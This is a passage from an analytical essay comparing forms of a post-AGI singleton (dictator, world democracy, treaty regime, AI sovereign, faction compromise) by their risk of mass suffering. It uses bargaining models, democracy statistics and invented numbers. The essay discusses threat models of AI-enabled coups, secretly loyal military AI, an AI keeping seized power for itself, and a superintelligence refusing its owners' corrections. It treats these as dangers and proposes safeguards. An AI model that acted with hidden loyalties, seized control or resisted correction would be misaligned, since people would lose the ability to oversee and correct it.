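Kohlberg and Neyman extend the solution to many players, which lets them calculate the value of the power to obstruct. If a large number of people can produce nothing without one regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth 25% of their output in possible side payments. If they need approval from two regulators, the two positions together are worth 42%. If either regulator's approval is enough, the two together are worth only 8.5%. A compromise that gave every party a veto would therefore create many opportunities for extortion.

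Punishment makes obstruction much less valuable. If the regulator's penalty for carrying out the threat equals a fraction c of the lost output, the value of its position is multiplied by (1 − c)². A penalty equal to half the damage would therefore remove three quarters of that value. This assumes that somebody can impose the penalty, which is easy for an established singleton but hard while factions are still fighting over who will run it. Threats may therefore be most dangerous while the singleton is being founded.

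Forethought worries that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. It also argues that carried-out threats could ruin the future even if they used only a small part of its resources. If such threats are carried out, it considers a mostly great future unlikely on any view that weighs bad things much more heavily than good ones. It isn't sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would be stable.

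Compassion can attract threats, because threatening animals only works as extortion if someone cares about them. Baumann notes in his post for the Center on Long-Term Risk that more compassion might increase agential suffering for reasons like this, even as it reduces the other kinds. Ord raises a milder version of the problem. If people know that Victoria pays others to stop eating meat, someone might start eating it to be paid to stop.

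Surrogate goals are one proposed safeguard. If an AI negotiates for the faction that wants the ban, its designers could make it care about some harmless event, such as the printing of a certain string of random numbers, exactly as much as it cares about the painful process. An opponent could then extort just as much by threatening to print the numbers, and nobody would suffer if talks failed. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that the opponent loses nothing by this, whereas a commitment never to give in to threats would make the opponent worse off. But the opponent has to believe that the AI cares about the numbers. Since the two threats would work equally well, it would also help if the harmless one took fewer resources to carry out. The AI's faction can still lose its resources to extortion, so surrogate goals protect the potential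 victims better than they protect the ban.

### Goods that everyone values a little

In the example, only the smallest faction cared about the painful process. Usually many people care slightly about such a process, but each cares more about private projects. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming.

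Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves or with flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own copies a thousand times as much as the civilisations, and nobody values anyone else's copies. Acting alone, everyone makes copies. But if they all agree to create civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes them a thousand times better off.

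Suppose N people each give up one unit of private spending for the shared good, and each values a unit of the shared good at m units of private spending. Each person loses 1 and gains m × N, so the deal is worthwhile if N ≥ 1/m. If people value preventing torture only a ten-thousandth as much as their private projects, 10,000 people are enough.

This is a reason to spread power widely, as long as people can coordinate. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the world has $100 trillion to spend. Neither a single ruler nor 10 billion people each acting alone would spend anything on the shared good, but the same 10 billion people would spend $99 trillion on it if they coordinated.

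Without coordination, however, spreading power can make things worse. If people care less about each additional private luxury, a dictator eventually has enough luxuries and may spend the rest of their wealth on shared goods, while billions of people with small fortunes would still be buying luxuries.

Coordinating to fund a shared good is difficult because everyone would prefer that others pay. People could sign a contract that takes effect only if everybody joins, but then a single refusal would block it. If 90% were enough, many people would hope to be among the other 10%. With advanced technology, people might even change their own values to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax people for goods they vote for. A singleton has the power to tax by definition, which is an advantage over a world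 of independent powers.

The same arithmetic applies when people jointly fund something terrible. Suppose that 15% of the million people, a share within the range that the survey on eternal punishment found across six countries, have a slight wish to see wrongdoers suffer forever. These 150,000 people would fund this together if each valued it at 1/150,000 of their private projects. Forethought recognises that people might coordinate on excessive punishment, but doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. That may be true on average, but even a small amount of spending on torture could be a suffering risk. A ban on torture should therefore limit what groups can agree to fund as well as what individuals can do.

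The argument also depends on how people respond to prices. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If they kept doing this, coordination wouldn't lead them to give any more.

### How many people should hold power

If sharing power widely helps people fund moral public goods but also gives power to more people who are dangerous, there may be a best number of powerholders. In its essay on moral diversity, Forethought estimates that this number is between 10,000 and 1,000,000.

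The core of its model has four kinds of people. "Bodhisattvas" have worked out the correct values and spend most of their resources on them. "Rivals" want the same distant resources for incompatible purposes. Easygoers have modest wants and leave those resources to the bodhisattvas and rivals. "Destroyers" would ruin everything if they could. The bodhisattvas and rivals divide the resources between them, and the value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share, or zero if there is even one destroyer.

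A small group of powerholders probably includes no bodhisattva, so adding people helps. Once the group includes some, adding people mostly increases the risk of including a destroyer. Forethought finds that adding people starts to do more harm than good at about 10,000 powerholders. Without destroyers, adding people keeps helping up to roughly a million, and the argument from moral public goods gives a similar figure.

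The model assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen living people do, but a group that had seized power together would be much more alike. It also assumes that the correct moral view values each extra galaxy as much as the last. Its frequencies are rough guesses, ranging from one in four to one in a million for bodhisattvas and from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million for destroyers. Forethought suspects that the best number of powerholders is higher than the model's estimate, partly because it doubts that one person could destroy everything.

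For judging suffering risks, the biggest problem is the zero. An empty universe might deserve a score of zero, but one full of torture would be far worse. It is easy to see what difference this makes by fixing the frequencies. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival and one in a million is a destroyer. The best possible future scores 1, and a future with a destroyer scores −L. With N powerholders, the expected value is approximately

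½ × (1 − e^(−0.0002N)) × e^(−0.000001N) − L × (1 − e^(−0.000001N))

| Score if there is a destroyer | Best number of powerholders | Expected value at that number | Expected value with a million powerholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 26,500 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| −1 | about 21,000 | 0.46 | −0.45 |
| −10 | about 11,300 | 0.33 | −6.1 |
| −100 | as few as possible | about 0 | −63 |

In the last row, the first people to receive power each add a one-in-10,000 chance of a future worth 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of a future worth −100. These cancel out, and giving power to more people after that does more harm than good. On these numbers, someone who thinks the worst futures are more than 100 times as bad as the best are good would want very few people to hold power.

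But all this assumes that one destroyer can act alone, and a singleton can by definition prevent much unilateral action. If it stopped 999 of every 1,000 destroyers, the best number of powerholders in the last row would rise to about 34,500, with an expected value of 0.50. A million powerholders would have an expected value of 0.40 instead of −63. A good system for stopping rogue powerholders therefore matters much more than the exact number of powerholders.

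Such a system might not be so dependable, because if the same police protect everyone, a single failure could free every destroyer at once. The singleton also has to watch what powerholders do inside their own galaxies, since sadists may be much more common than one in a million.

### Who can hold a compromise to account

A compromise singleton is accountable to the parties, roughly in proportion to their power. Tomasik accepts that this conflicts with most people's ideas of fairness, but sees no way to avoid it. A party's own values may give every animal the same weight as a human, but how much those values shape the final arrangement depends on the party's power.

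Small parties also have to worry about the others joining forces. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend Nash's approach to cover this by requiring any bargain to give a group at least what it could get by breaking away. In the example of the painful process, the two larger factions could fight the smallest together and expect 95 between them. The deal gives them 99, so they have no reason to leave. If the smallest faction's power fell below 1%, they would do better by fighting.

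A small party should therefore find out what it could do if the others broke their promise. It needs the right to inspect the factories where the process might continue, and a penalty that applies automatically if it does. A veto over all public business would be stronger, but the party could also use it to extort concessions unrelated to suffering. A right to take violations to any one of several courts would be harder to abuse or block.

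The three-faction example supports Baumann's view that slight concern for suffering can have a large effect under a fair compromise, since a faction with 5% of the power ended a practice that nobody else minded. Forethought similarly argues that a minority that cares about digital minds could persuade the majority to improve their welfare if doing so required little sacrifice. Baumann adds that technology may make suffering easier to avoid, as with better methods of stunning animals before slaughter.

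However, stunning doesn't improve the months an animal may spend in a cage, and better conditions often cost more. Beings without power also aren't parties to the bargain, so even cheap protections for them are safe only as long as a powerful sponsor wants them. The smallest faction was an ideal sponsor because it wanted only the ban. Most real sponsors want other things too, and a richer party could offer them something they want more than the protections.

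A sponsor may also not know that anyone needs help. Forethought points out that designers could make digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. Others might suffer without being able to show it. A compromise could partly compensate by reserving some power, perhaps 1%, for an office whose only task is to look for overlooked suffering and bargain on the victims' behalf. The office would have to be barred from trading this task away.

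### Who enforces the bargain when power shifts

A deal reflects the balance of power when the parties make it. If the largest faction's share of power later grew from 60% to 90%, it would have little reason to keep honoring a ban that another faction wanted. Repeated dealings normally discourage cheating because a cheater loses future trades, but a party that controls everything no longer needs those trades.

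Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* discusses a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to share future resources, made while neither knows which will dominate. Third parties, and AI systems that help each side bind itself, would enforce the agreement. A singleton has no outside parties, so the means of enforcement would have to be built into it from the start.

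One way to carry out a compromise is to give a single machine the bargained aims and let it rule. A reader's comment below *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes that the two countries build a joint superintelligence, because war and threats might otherwise continue into space. This would solve the enforcement problem, but it would create an AI sovereign that is hard to correct. If its makers misunderstood the ban, the smallest faction would have given up its power for nothing.

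Another way is to keep the factions strong enough to check each other. For example, each could command some of the police machines, and any large operation would require machines from several factions. This would work only while no faction could secretly build more machines.

Distance makes both approaches harder. Tomasik considers a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Representatives from the edge would need 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take just as long to travel back. Within the Milky Way, a round of negotiation would still take about 100,000 years. Whoever controls a distant galaxy could destroy the inspectors and deny it, and others could not easily find out.

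Tomasik therefore thinks the factions should divide the future before anyone leaves. They could give each faction its own region, or send the same agreed mixture of factions everywhere. The mixture looks much safer for preventing suffering, because the people who want the ban would be present wherever the painful process might start. In separate regions, they would control their own galaxies but know almost nothing about the rest. Even a mixture depends on minds keeping their values for billions of years, which Tomasik considers very hard.

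### Fixed terms or renegotiation

The parties also have to decide when to make the deal and whether they can reopen it. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that some gains exist only while the outcome is uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. A faction with a 60% chance of winning may agree to protect animals if it wins in exchange for concessions if it loses, but it no longer has that reason to agree once it has won.

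An early deal can undervalue a cause that is still growing. Tomasik compares a moral movement to a young company whose founders must decide whether to sell. Suppose people who care about digital minds have 1% of the power today, with an even chance of staying there or growing to 20%. Their expected share is about 10%, so they would be foolish to accept a permanent deal worth 1%. They might still accept one if they expected somebody else to take over before they had time to grow.

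Renegotiation lets the parties update a compromise to account for new discoveries, such as evidence that some kind of software can suffer. But each renegotiation also creates a new disagreement point, which gives the parties a new opportunity to make threats. If failing to agree means returning to open conflict, the strongest party can demand repeal of the ban each time it becomes more powerful.

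Keeping the existing terms in force whenever talks failed would be safer because it would remove the threat of conflict, but it would also protect overlooked cruelties, as a unanimity rule does in a treaty regime. The default should therefore depend on the subject. The old division of a galaxy could stand if the parties can't agree on a new one, but if they can't agree on whether a new kind of mind suffers, the ban should cover it until they do. That would give those who profit from using such minds a reason to settle the question.

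## How one form can turn into another

A singleton can change form, sometimes without a vote or an announcement, just as the terms of a compromise can change whenever the parties renegotiate. Someone who approves a world democracy may therefore also be approving whatever form replaces it.

To use invented numbers, suppose a world democracy has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and a world dictatorship has a 2% chance each year of returning to democracy. By the formula used earlier for failure and recovery, the world would spend 20% of the long run under dictators. If loyal machines cut the yearly chance of return to 0.05%, that share would rise to 91%. The democracy is equally well designed in both cases, but choosing it is much riskier in the second.

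Five changes seem most likely, and each can leave the old form intact on paper.

| Change | How control moves | What may look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy to dictatorship | One person or group takes command of the army, the police or the best AI | Elections, parliament and courts |
| Treaty body to government | The inspectorate acquires its own revenue, courts and forces | Separate member states |
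| Treaty regime to rule by its strongest member | One country outgrows the rest or supplies the enforcement | The treaty and everyone's votes |
| Compromise to rule by one faction | The faction that runs enforcement no longer needs the others' consent | The agreed terms |
| Any human order to rule by AI | Officials depend on machines they can't check or replace | The officials' titles and signatures |

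### Coups that need no soldiers

Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power, in which other people can stop anyone who tries to take over. Some people argue that superintelligence would end this balance by default, because whoever controlled it could defeat everyone else combined. For example, the head of a government research programme might build the first superintelligence and decide to keep it. The superintelligence could then defeat any troops the president sent to the data centres, and the legislature would have no way to enforce an order to give up control. On this view it matters little whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence first, because democracy would survive only while the person in control allowed it to.

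Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, explain how a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. They warn that military AI could obey only a head of state or be secretly loyal to its developer. They also warn that a few insiders could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until nobody could resist them.

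They propose safeguards against each route. Developers should train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and independent auditors should look for hidden loyalties. Governments should buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one developer's secret loyalty doesn't affect them all. Several bodies should have access to the most capable models, and 80,000 Hours suggests the legislature and outside auditors. It also warns that powerful people may remove safeguards that get in their way.

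A rule that AI must obey the law is also hard to apply in a crisis. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law. Soldiers entered the parliament building but didn't stop members from gathering, and within hours the members voted to end martial law. Machines in the soldiers' place would have needed to decide that night whose orders were lawful. If their makers had designed them to follow the president until a court ruled otherwise, they might have prevented the vote.

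A person who seizes power with the help of AI might not keep it for long. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that such a person has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it. An AI with its own aims could then keep the power for itself.

### Elections that stop mattering

Democracy can also end without a coup. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, a five-year term would contain about 50 years of change, and most important decisions might arise and be settled between elections. 80,000 Hours adds that voters may rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, while those companies provide most of the government's revenue. Elections could then continue without voters learning what is at stake.

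Elections are already a poor guide to who has power. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46% of the world's people live in electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections without enough freedom or fairness to count as democracies. It also reports that in the United States, the legislature's constraints on the president fell by a third on V-Dem's scale in 2025, while the quality of elections hardly changed.

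Hungary under Viktor Orbán shows how much can change while voting continues. Parliament became "an automatic voting machine", as the constitutional scholar Gábor Attila Tóth puts it in Tóth and Hinsey (2026), *Rebuilding a Constitutional Democracy*, and the state of emergency became permanent. But when Orbán lost the election of April 2026, he left office and gave up control of the police and the army, so Hungarian elections still mattered in the most important sense. A world government's elections would not transfer that control if the same company or committee ran the enforcement machines whoever won.

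### Whether power could stay distributed

The claim that superintelligence would end democracy depends on one group getting far ahead. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons that might not happen. AI that improves AI may bring only modest gains, so rivals could keep up. People who hold power today, including voters and the press, have strong reasons to resist a newcomer. Would-be dictators might also hesitate to use an AI that could turn on them.

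Defenders can use AI too, but whether they can stop a takeover depends on the size of the leader's advantage. Suppose ten organisations each run the same number of equally capable AIs, and one organisation develops a new model and tries to take over. If each new AI is worth five old ones, the other nine organisations together are still stronger, by nine to five, but they lose if each is worth 20. They also have to notice the attempt in time and act together. Sharing AI widely makes a takeover harder but gives more people access to dangerous capabilities.

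A superintelligence that protected democracy even against its owners would avoid this problem. But it would have to refuse some of their corrections, so it might protect the right to vote from every threat and also permanently block a better system that nobody has thought of yet.

The argument therefore seems right if one group has a large lead, but such a lead seems less likely to arise by default than the argument assumes. Outsiders can partly measure the lead by comparing the best AI inside a laboratory with the best that others can use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries beforehand, which would help keep the lead small.

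### How often democracies break down and recover

The V-Dem Institute counted 99 episodes between 1900 and 2023 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. In about 80% of them, the country became an autocracy. This percentage probably somewhat overstates how often decline ends in autocracy, because V-Dem counts only large declines and so misses small ones that countries quickly reverse.

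Of the episodes of democratic decline that began after 1993, 41 had ended in breakdown. If there were about 90 democracies in a typical year, roughly 1.5% broke down each year. At that rate, a democracy would have about a 78% chance of breaking down at least once in a century. But the risk isn't evenly spread, since 54% of democracies had no such decline in those three decades.

More recent figures are worse. Nord and colleagues found 44 countries becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 becoming more so. Twenty-eight of the 44 began as democracies, and democracy has already broken down in 15 of those. Kaufman (2025) considers the worldwide record of collapse "far from catastrophic". Liberal democracies had fallen from 24% to 19% of countries since 2010, but the share of countries with some form of democracy was still close to its all-time high in 2023. He adds that much of the damage stops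 short of collapse. Nord and colleagues stress instead that 74% of people now live in autocracies, a figure that depends heavily on a few large countries such as India. Counting countries is more useful for estimating how often democracies fail, and the number of democracies fell gradually, from 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025.

These changes have a direct connection with suffering. Nord and colleagues report that torture became substantially worse in 33 countries over the past decade.

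Democracies often recover if they stop a decline quickly. According to the V-Dem Institute, democracy broke down and was then restored in 46% of the 99 episodes of decline, and countries usually stopped the decline within about five years. Independent courts and election authorities helped, as did united oppositions, but legislatures could do little once a decline had begun. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down had returned to its earlier level after more than ten years of decline.

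Hungary is now testing that limit. Orbán governed for 16 years, and according to *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026), his party designed its system to outlast its time in office. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, has closed an office that intimidated civil society groups and created another to recover stolen public assets. Carothers considers the early signs good, but it is too soon to count Hungary as a full recovery. Hungary is also getting help that a singleton couldn't, because it is joining the European Union's public prosecutor's office, which can investigate corruption from outside.

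### From a treaty to a government or an empire

A treaty body can grow into a government because the powers it needs to enforce one rule work just as well for others. A body that inspects data centres, for example, needs money, courts to settle disputes and forces to protect its inspectors. Once these exist, member states will be tempted to use them for the next problem.

The United States became a government in a similar way. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress couldn't levy taxes, and an amendment needed the consent of all thirteen states. The delegates who met in 1787 to revise the Articles instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states ratified it. A unanimity rule may therefore be weaker than it looks. A world treaty body could replace its founding treaty in the same way, either to ban a cruelty that one government had protected or to escape a ban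 that its founders meant to be permanent.

A strong member can also take over a treaty regime. In the Delian League, an alliance of Greek cities against Persia, many members preferred paying money to supplying ships. Athens used the money to strengthen its own fleet. When Naxos tried to leave, Athens forced it back in. Governments that paid the most technologically advanced member to supply all the inspection machines would take the same risk.

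80,000 Hours describes a slower route, in which one country outgrows the rest of the world. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and grows by 30% a year, while the others grow by 3%. It would produce more than half after five years and about 99% after 25. This would probably require a lasting monopoly on the best AI and a very determined effort, so it is far from certain. If it happened, the other members could keep their votes, but any protection for digital minds would depend on what that country wanted.

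### From a compromise to rule by its enforcer

An invented example from 80,000 Hours shows how one party could gain control of a compromise without breaking it. An American council of officials and AI executives controls the country's AI development. A company called Apex has only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the proposal fails. The executives could eventually take over openly, but they already get what they want without doing so.

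The same thing could happen in the earlier example of three factions, where the smallest gave up its chance of ruling in exchange for a ban on a painful industrial process. If the largest faction later ran all the police machines and inspections, it could restart the process and report that the factories were empty. The ban would still be law, and the smallest faction might go on believing that it had made a good deal.

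### When states no longer need people

An order run by humans can pass to AI even if nobody tries to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But they also serve people because they depend on human work and thought, and this dependence leads even a selfish government to serve its people. The dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

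In the United States, pay for human work has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century. If AI replaced that work, that money would mostly go to the owners of AI, and people would lose their value as taxpayers and the power to strike.

Each step towards this could seem reasonable. A company whose managers check every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. Students stop training for jobs that machines will soon do, so fewer people understand the work well enough to supervise it. The most automated companies grow rich and lobby against rules that would slow them down. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay wealthy for a long time while losing influence, or might eventually be unable to afford land and energy because AI could use them more profitably. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

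Oil offers a rough test, because it also lets a government fund itself without taxing people's work. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax and receive generous benefits, but in 2024 its emir dissolved the elected National Assembly indefinitely. Most of Kuwait's residents are foreigners, who never had a vote. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that a democracy whose institutions are already strong can survive without depending on taxpayers, although oil never replaced Norway's workers, soldiers or officials.

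Farmed animals show what can happen to beings whose consent an institution doesn't need. Farms depend on them completely, but farmers can often make more money by treating them badly. Humans in an automated economy would at least start with laws and property, while digital workers might start with neither. If people lost control of the economy, they would also lose the ability to help digital workers.

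Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends heavily on competition, because those who refuse to hand decisions to AI lose out to those who hand them over. A singleton has no rivals at the top, so it could keep human judges and inspectors even though they are slower. But its companies and departments would still compete with each other, so it would have to set limits for all of them while its officials still understood what they were limiting.

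### Changes for the better

Some dictatorships become democracies. The Seychelles was an electoral autocracy in 2012 and is now a liberal democracy, where the opposition took office peacefully after the 2020 and 2025 elections. Fiji had its first constitutional transfer of power this century after its 2022 election. Nord and colleagues report a 70% success rate for autocracies that start to democratise, but that rate covers only the ten now doing so, seven of which have become democracies, and excludes attempts that failed earlier. *A New Approach to the Quantitative Study of Democratization* lists four periods of liberalisation in Albania between 1919 and 2002 and classes none of them as a democratic transition.

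Outsiders have sometimes helped force a dictator from power. Yahya Jammeh, the dictator of The Gambia, lost an election in 2016 but left only after troops from neighbouring countries crossed the border. A world dictator who lost an election would face no foreign troops.

Recoveries can also fail. Zambia restored its democracy after a breakdown, but Nord and colleagues say its new government is now undoing rights and institutions.

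### When to believe a promised handover

A provisional authority takes power for a limited time or task, such as preventing war until people can agree on a world constitution. This may be the most tempting way to create a singleton, because its founders can promise that any harm will be temporary. Such promises have a mixed record. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for up to six months, and for about three centuries they stepped down as required. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit, and Julius Caesar took it for life. In Burkina Faso and Niger, the soldiers who seized power in 2022 and 2023 have postponed elections.

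Chile's 1980 constitution required a vote on whether Augusto Pinochet should rule for another eight years. He lost it in 1988. That night the head of the air force told reporters that Pinochet had lost, and the other commanders refused to give Pinochet emergency powers. He handed over the presidency in 1990. The fixed date mattered, but so did other people's command of part of the armed forces. If every unit had been a machine that obeyed Pinochet, he would not have needed the other commanders' consent.

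A promised handover is most credible if someone else will have enough force on the last day to compel it. For a world authority, this could mean building its machines to stop following its orders on a fixed date unless several independent bodies renew its permission to give them. People would have to test this in advance, because an authority that could rewrite the software could remove the date.

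A short term also helps. If a ruler has a 5% chance each year of finding an excuse to stay, a two-year authority has about a 90% chance of ending on time, compared with about 36% for a 20-year authority. A ruler who expects to die in prison after leaving will try much harder to stay, so it may be worth guaranteeing the ruler's safety, although that is a terrible thing to promise a torturer.

A ruler giving up some power early is also a good sign. Magyar's party has more than two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, which gives it great influence over the constitution. He has committed to electoral reform, and Szijarto (2026) asks in *Will Hungary’s Liberation From Orbán Lead to Lasting Democratization?* whether he can curb his own supermajority. Doing so while he is popular would be more convincing than doing so just before a likely defeat, when any politician would want to limit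 the next government.

The parties to a new world order should settle these terms before anyone has decisive power, because whoever gains it may then have no reason to agree to them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people make them before AI progress speeds up dramatically.

### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can check any proposed singleton for these dangers in the following order.

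1. **Find out who could seize enforcement.** The obvious candidates are the head of government, the generals, the strongest member state and the faction that runs the police. The list should also include the companies that supply the AI, the engineers who can update it, and the AI itself.
2. **Find out what would stop each of them.** Ignore any safeguard that the candidate could switch off, retrain or replace. If the courts, the press and the auditors all rely on the candidate's AI, count them as one safeguard at most. Those that remain need enough force to act, or control of something the candidate can't do without.
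3. **Estimate how soon others would notice.** Suppose a seizure takes 14 days and inspectors visit every 90 days. If it begins at a random time, the chance of a visit before it is complete is only about 16%. Monthly visits would raise this to about 47%. The inspectors also need time to raise the alarm and get help, so a visit on the thirteenth day may be useless.
4. **Judge the order that would result.** If a candidate would probably succeed, the reviewer should ask what that candidate would do to prisoners, animals and digital minds, and whether anyone could later reverse it.

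Reviewers should repeat the procedure whenever a much more capable AI enters service, a supplier changes or a government declares an emergency. They should also monitor press freedom between reviews, because 32 of the 44 countries now becoming less democratic have increased media censorship.

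## A worked comparison of the five forms

A proposed singleton may be dangerous and still be better than the likely alternative, so a reviewer also needs to compare the forms with each other. That comparison requires some guesswork, and it helps to state the guesses and see which ones affect the result.

### The five forms side by side

The table describes a typical example of each form.

| | Dictator | World democracy | Treaty regime | AI sovereign | Compromise |
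|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Very low: nobody has a right to remove the ruler | High to voters, low to everyone else | Low: citizens act only through their governments | None, unless someone can still correct it | To the parties, according to their power |
| Stability | Medium, but very high if the ruler never dies | Medium: it can slide into dictatorship | High: vetoes block changes | Very high: it doesn't age or have heirs | Medium: it needs a lasting balance of power |
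| Self-correction | Quick if the ruler cares, otherwise it waits for an heir | Good for voters' complaints, slow for others' | Slow for common rules, though members can differ | Little once it refuses changes | Moderate: reopening the deal invites threats |
| Agential suffering | High: ruthless people tend to win power | Fairly low: a punitive minority has to bargain | Medium: borders protect cruel governments | Low, but extreme if its values are reversed | Medium: factions may carry out threats |
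| Incidental suffering | High: bad news doesn't reach the ruler | High: the victims can't vote | High: a narrow mandate overlooks it | Very high if it is indifferent: vast workforces and simulations | Medium: a small faction can secure cheap protections |
| Natural suffering | High, unless the ruler takes an interest | High: few voters care | High: it is outside the mandate | Low if it cares, high if it doesn't | High: lovers of wild nature may block help |

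Incidental suffering has the worst ratings overall, since only the compromise is rated as good as medium. The AI sovereign has the most conditional entries because so much depends on the goals its makers give it.

Adding up the entries would be a mistake, because high stability is good in an order that treats everyone well and terrible in one that doesn't. The model of failure and recovery accounts for this by including both how often each form enters a state of mass suffering and how quickly it leaves.

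### Assumptions for a numerical comparison

All the numbers in the next table are assumptions. The earlier model started every order in the good state. That would understate the risk from an AI sovereign, whose biggest danger is a mistake at its founding, so this version adds a chance of starting in the bad state.

| | Chance of a bad start | Failure rate, per year | Correction rate, per year | Severity | Victims |
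|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 20% | 0.5% | 1% | 3 | 1 |
| World democracy | 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Treaty regime | 10% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2 | 1 |
| AI sovereign | 10% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 | 10 |
| Compromise | 5% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2 | 1 |

"Severity" is how badly a typical victim suffers, and "victims" is the number of victims during a bad period. Both are relative to a world democracy, where the typical victim might be an animal in a factory farm.

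The dictator's correction rate is based on the assumption that a new ruler takes over about every 30 years and has a one-in-three chance of ending an existing abuse. At the failure rate used here, about one new ruler in seven starts an abuse. Severity is 3 because more of the suffering would be deliberate.

The democracy's correction rate lies between the 2% suggested earlier for abuses of voters and the 0.2% for abuses of beings who can't vote. Some members of a treaty regime would be dictatorships, so its failure rate is higher. For the treaty regime, the share of time in the bad state means the average share of member countries in that state.

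The AI sovereign has the same rates as the closed order in the earlier model, but ten times as many victims, because a superintelligence might create far more minds than people would. The compromise starts well because a small faction can negotiate protections that require little from the others when the parties make the deal. Its severity is 2 because in some of its failures somebody would carry out a threat.

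If s is the chance of a bad start, a the failure rate, c the correction rate and L the long-run share a/(a + c), the average share of the first T years in the bad state is

L + (s − L) × (1 − e^(−(a + c)T)) / ((a + c)T)

The score is this percentage multiplied by severity and the number of victims. A score of 100 represents as much suffering as there would be in a world democracy that was always in the bad state.

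### The ranking after a century and in the long run

| | Bad share, first century | Bad share, long run | Score, first century | Score, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World democracy | 11.7% | 16.7% | 12 | 17 |
| Compromise | 8.5% | 25.0% | 17 | 50 |
| Treaty regime | 15.2% | 28.6% | 30 | 57 |
| Dictator | 26.4% | 33.3% | 79 | 100 |
| AI sovereign | 10.4% | 50.0% | 104 | 500 |

Judged only by time in the bad state, the compromise would be best over the first century and the AI sovereign second. In the long run the democracy would be best and the AI sovereign worst, but the AI sovereign changes so slowly that its average time in the bad state would stay below the democracy's for nearly 1,700 years.

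This reversal disappears once the scores include severity and the number of victims. The five forms rank in the same order over both periods, though the democracy's lead over each of the others grows. The AI sovereign causes about nine times as much suffering as the democracy in the first century and 30 times as much in the long run. The five-point gap between the democracy and the compromise in the first century is too small to mean anything, given how rough the assumptions are.

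### What would change the ranking

The next table shows the point at which the democracy loses first place when one assumption changes and the others stay fixed.

| Assumption | Value used | First century | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy's chance of a bad start | 10% | Above 17% | Never |
| Democracy's failure rate | 0.1% | Above about 0.25% | Above 0.5% |
| Democracy's correction rate | 0.5% | Never | Below 0.1% |
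| Severity under a compromise | 2 | Below 1.4 | Below 0.7 |
| Victims under a dictator | 1 | Below 0.15 | Below 0.17 |
| AI sovereign's chance of a bad start | 10% | Below 0.7% | Never |
| AI sovereign's victims | 10 | Below 1.1 | Below 0.33 |

The democracy's lead over the compromise is the most fragile. Someone who expects the factions not to make threats might reasonably set severity under a compromise at 1, and would then prefer the compromise for the first century.

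A dictator would rank first with about a seventh as many victims, which could happen if the ruler had modest wants and left most of space empty. That assumption could plausibly hold for one person, but it would also have to hold for the heirs.

An AI sovereign would be the best order for the first century if its makers' chance of making a terrible mistake were less than about one in 150. They might eventually get the risk that low, but it is hard to see how they could convince anyone else of this beforehand.

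Last place in the ranking is less secure than first. If the AI sovereign had seven times as many victims as a democracy instead of ten, it would rank above the dictator in the first century.

Its long-run score is also the least reliable number in the comparison, because it depends on the ratio of two tiny rates that nobody can measure. If its failure rate were 0.001% a year instead of 0.01%, its long-run score would fall from 500 to 91, slightly better than the dictator's. If it never changed, there would be a 10% chance of permanent mass suffering and a 90% chance of none.

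### A small chance of permanent dictatorship

So far, no form has changed into another. Suppose instead that a world democracy has a small yearly chance of becoming a dictatorship that never ends. For simplicity, each form gets its long-run score in every year, which is 17 for the democracy and 100 for the dictatorship. The table gives the average score over three periods.

| Yearly chance of permanent dictatorship | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
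|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 17 | 21 | 47 |
| 0.1% | 21 | 47 | 92 |
| 1% | 47 | 92 | 99 |

Over periods longer than about 1,100 years, the democracy, with a 0.1% yearly chance of becoming a dictatorship, does worse than a compromise that never changes form. Over 10,000 years, halving the suffering that the democracy causes while it lasts would lower the average score only from 92 to 91, whereas reducing the yearly chance of dictatorship to 0.01% would lower it to 47.

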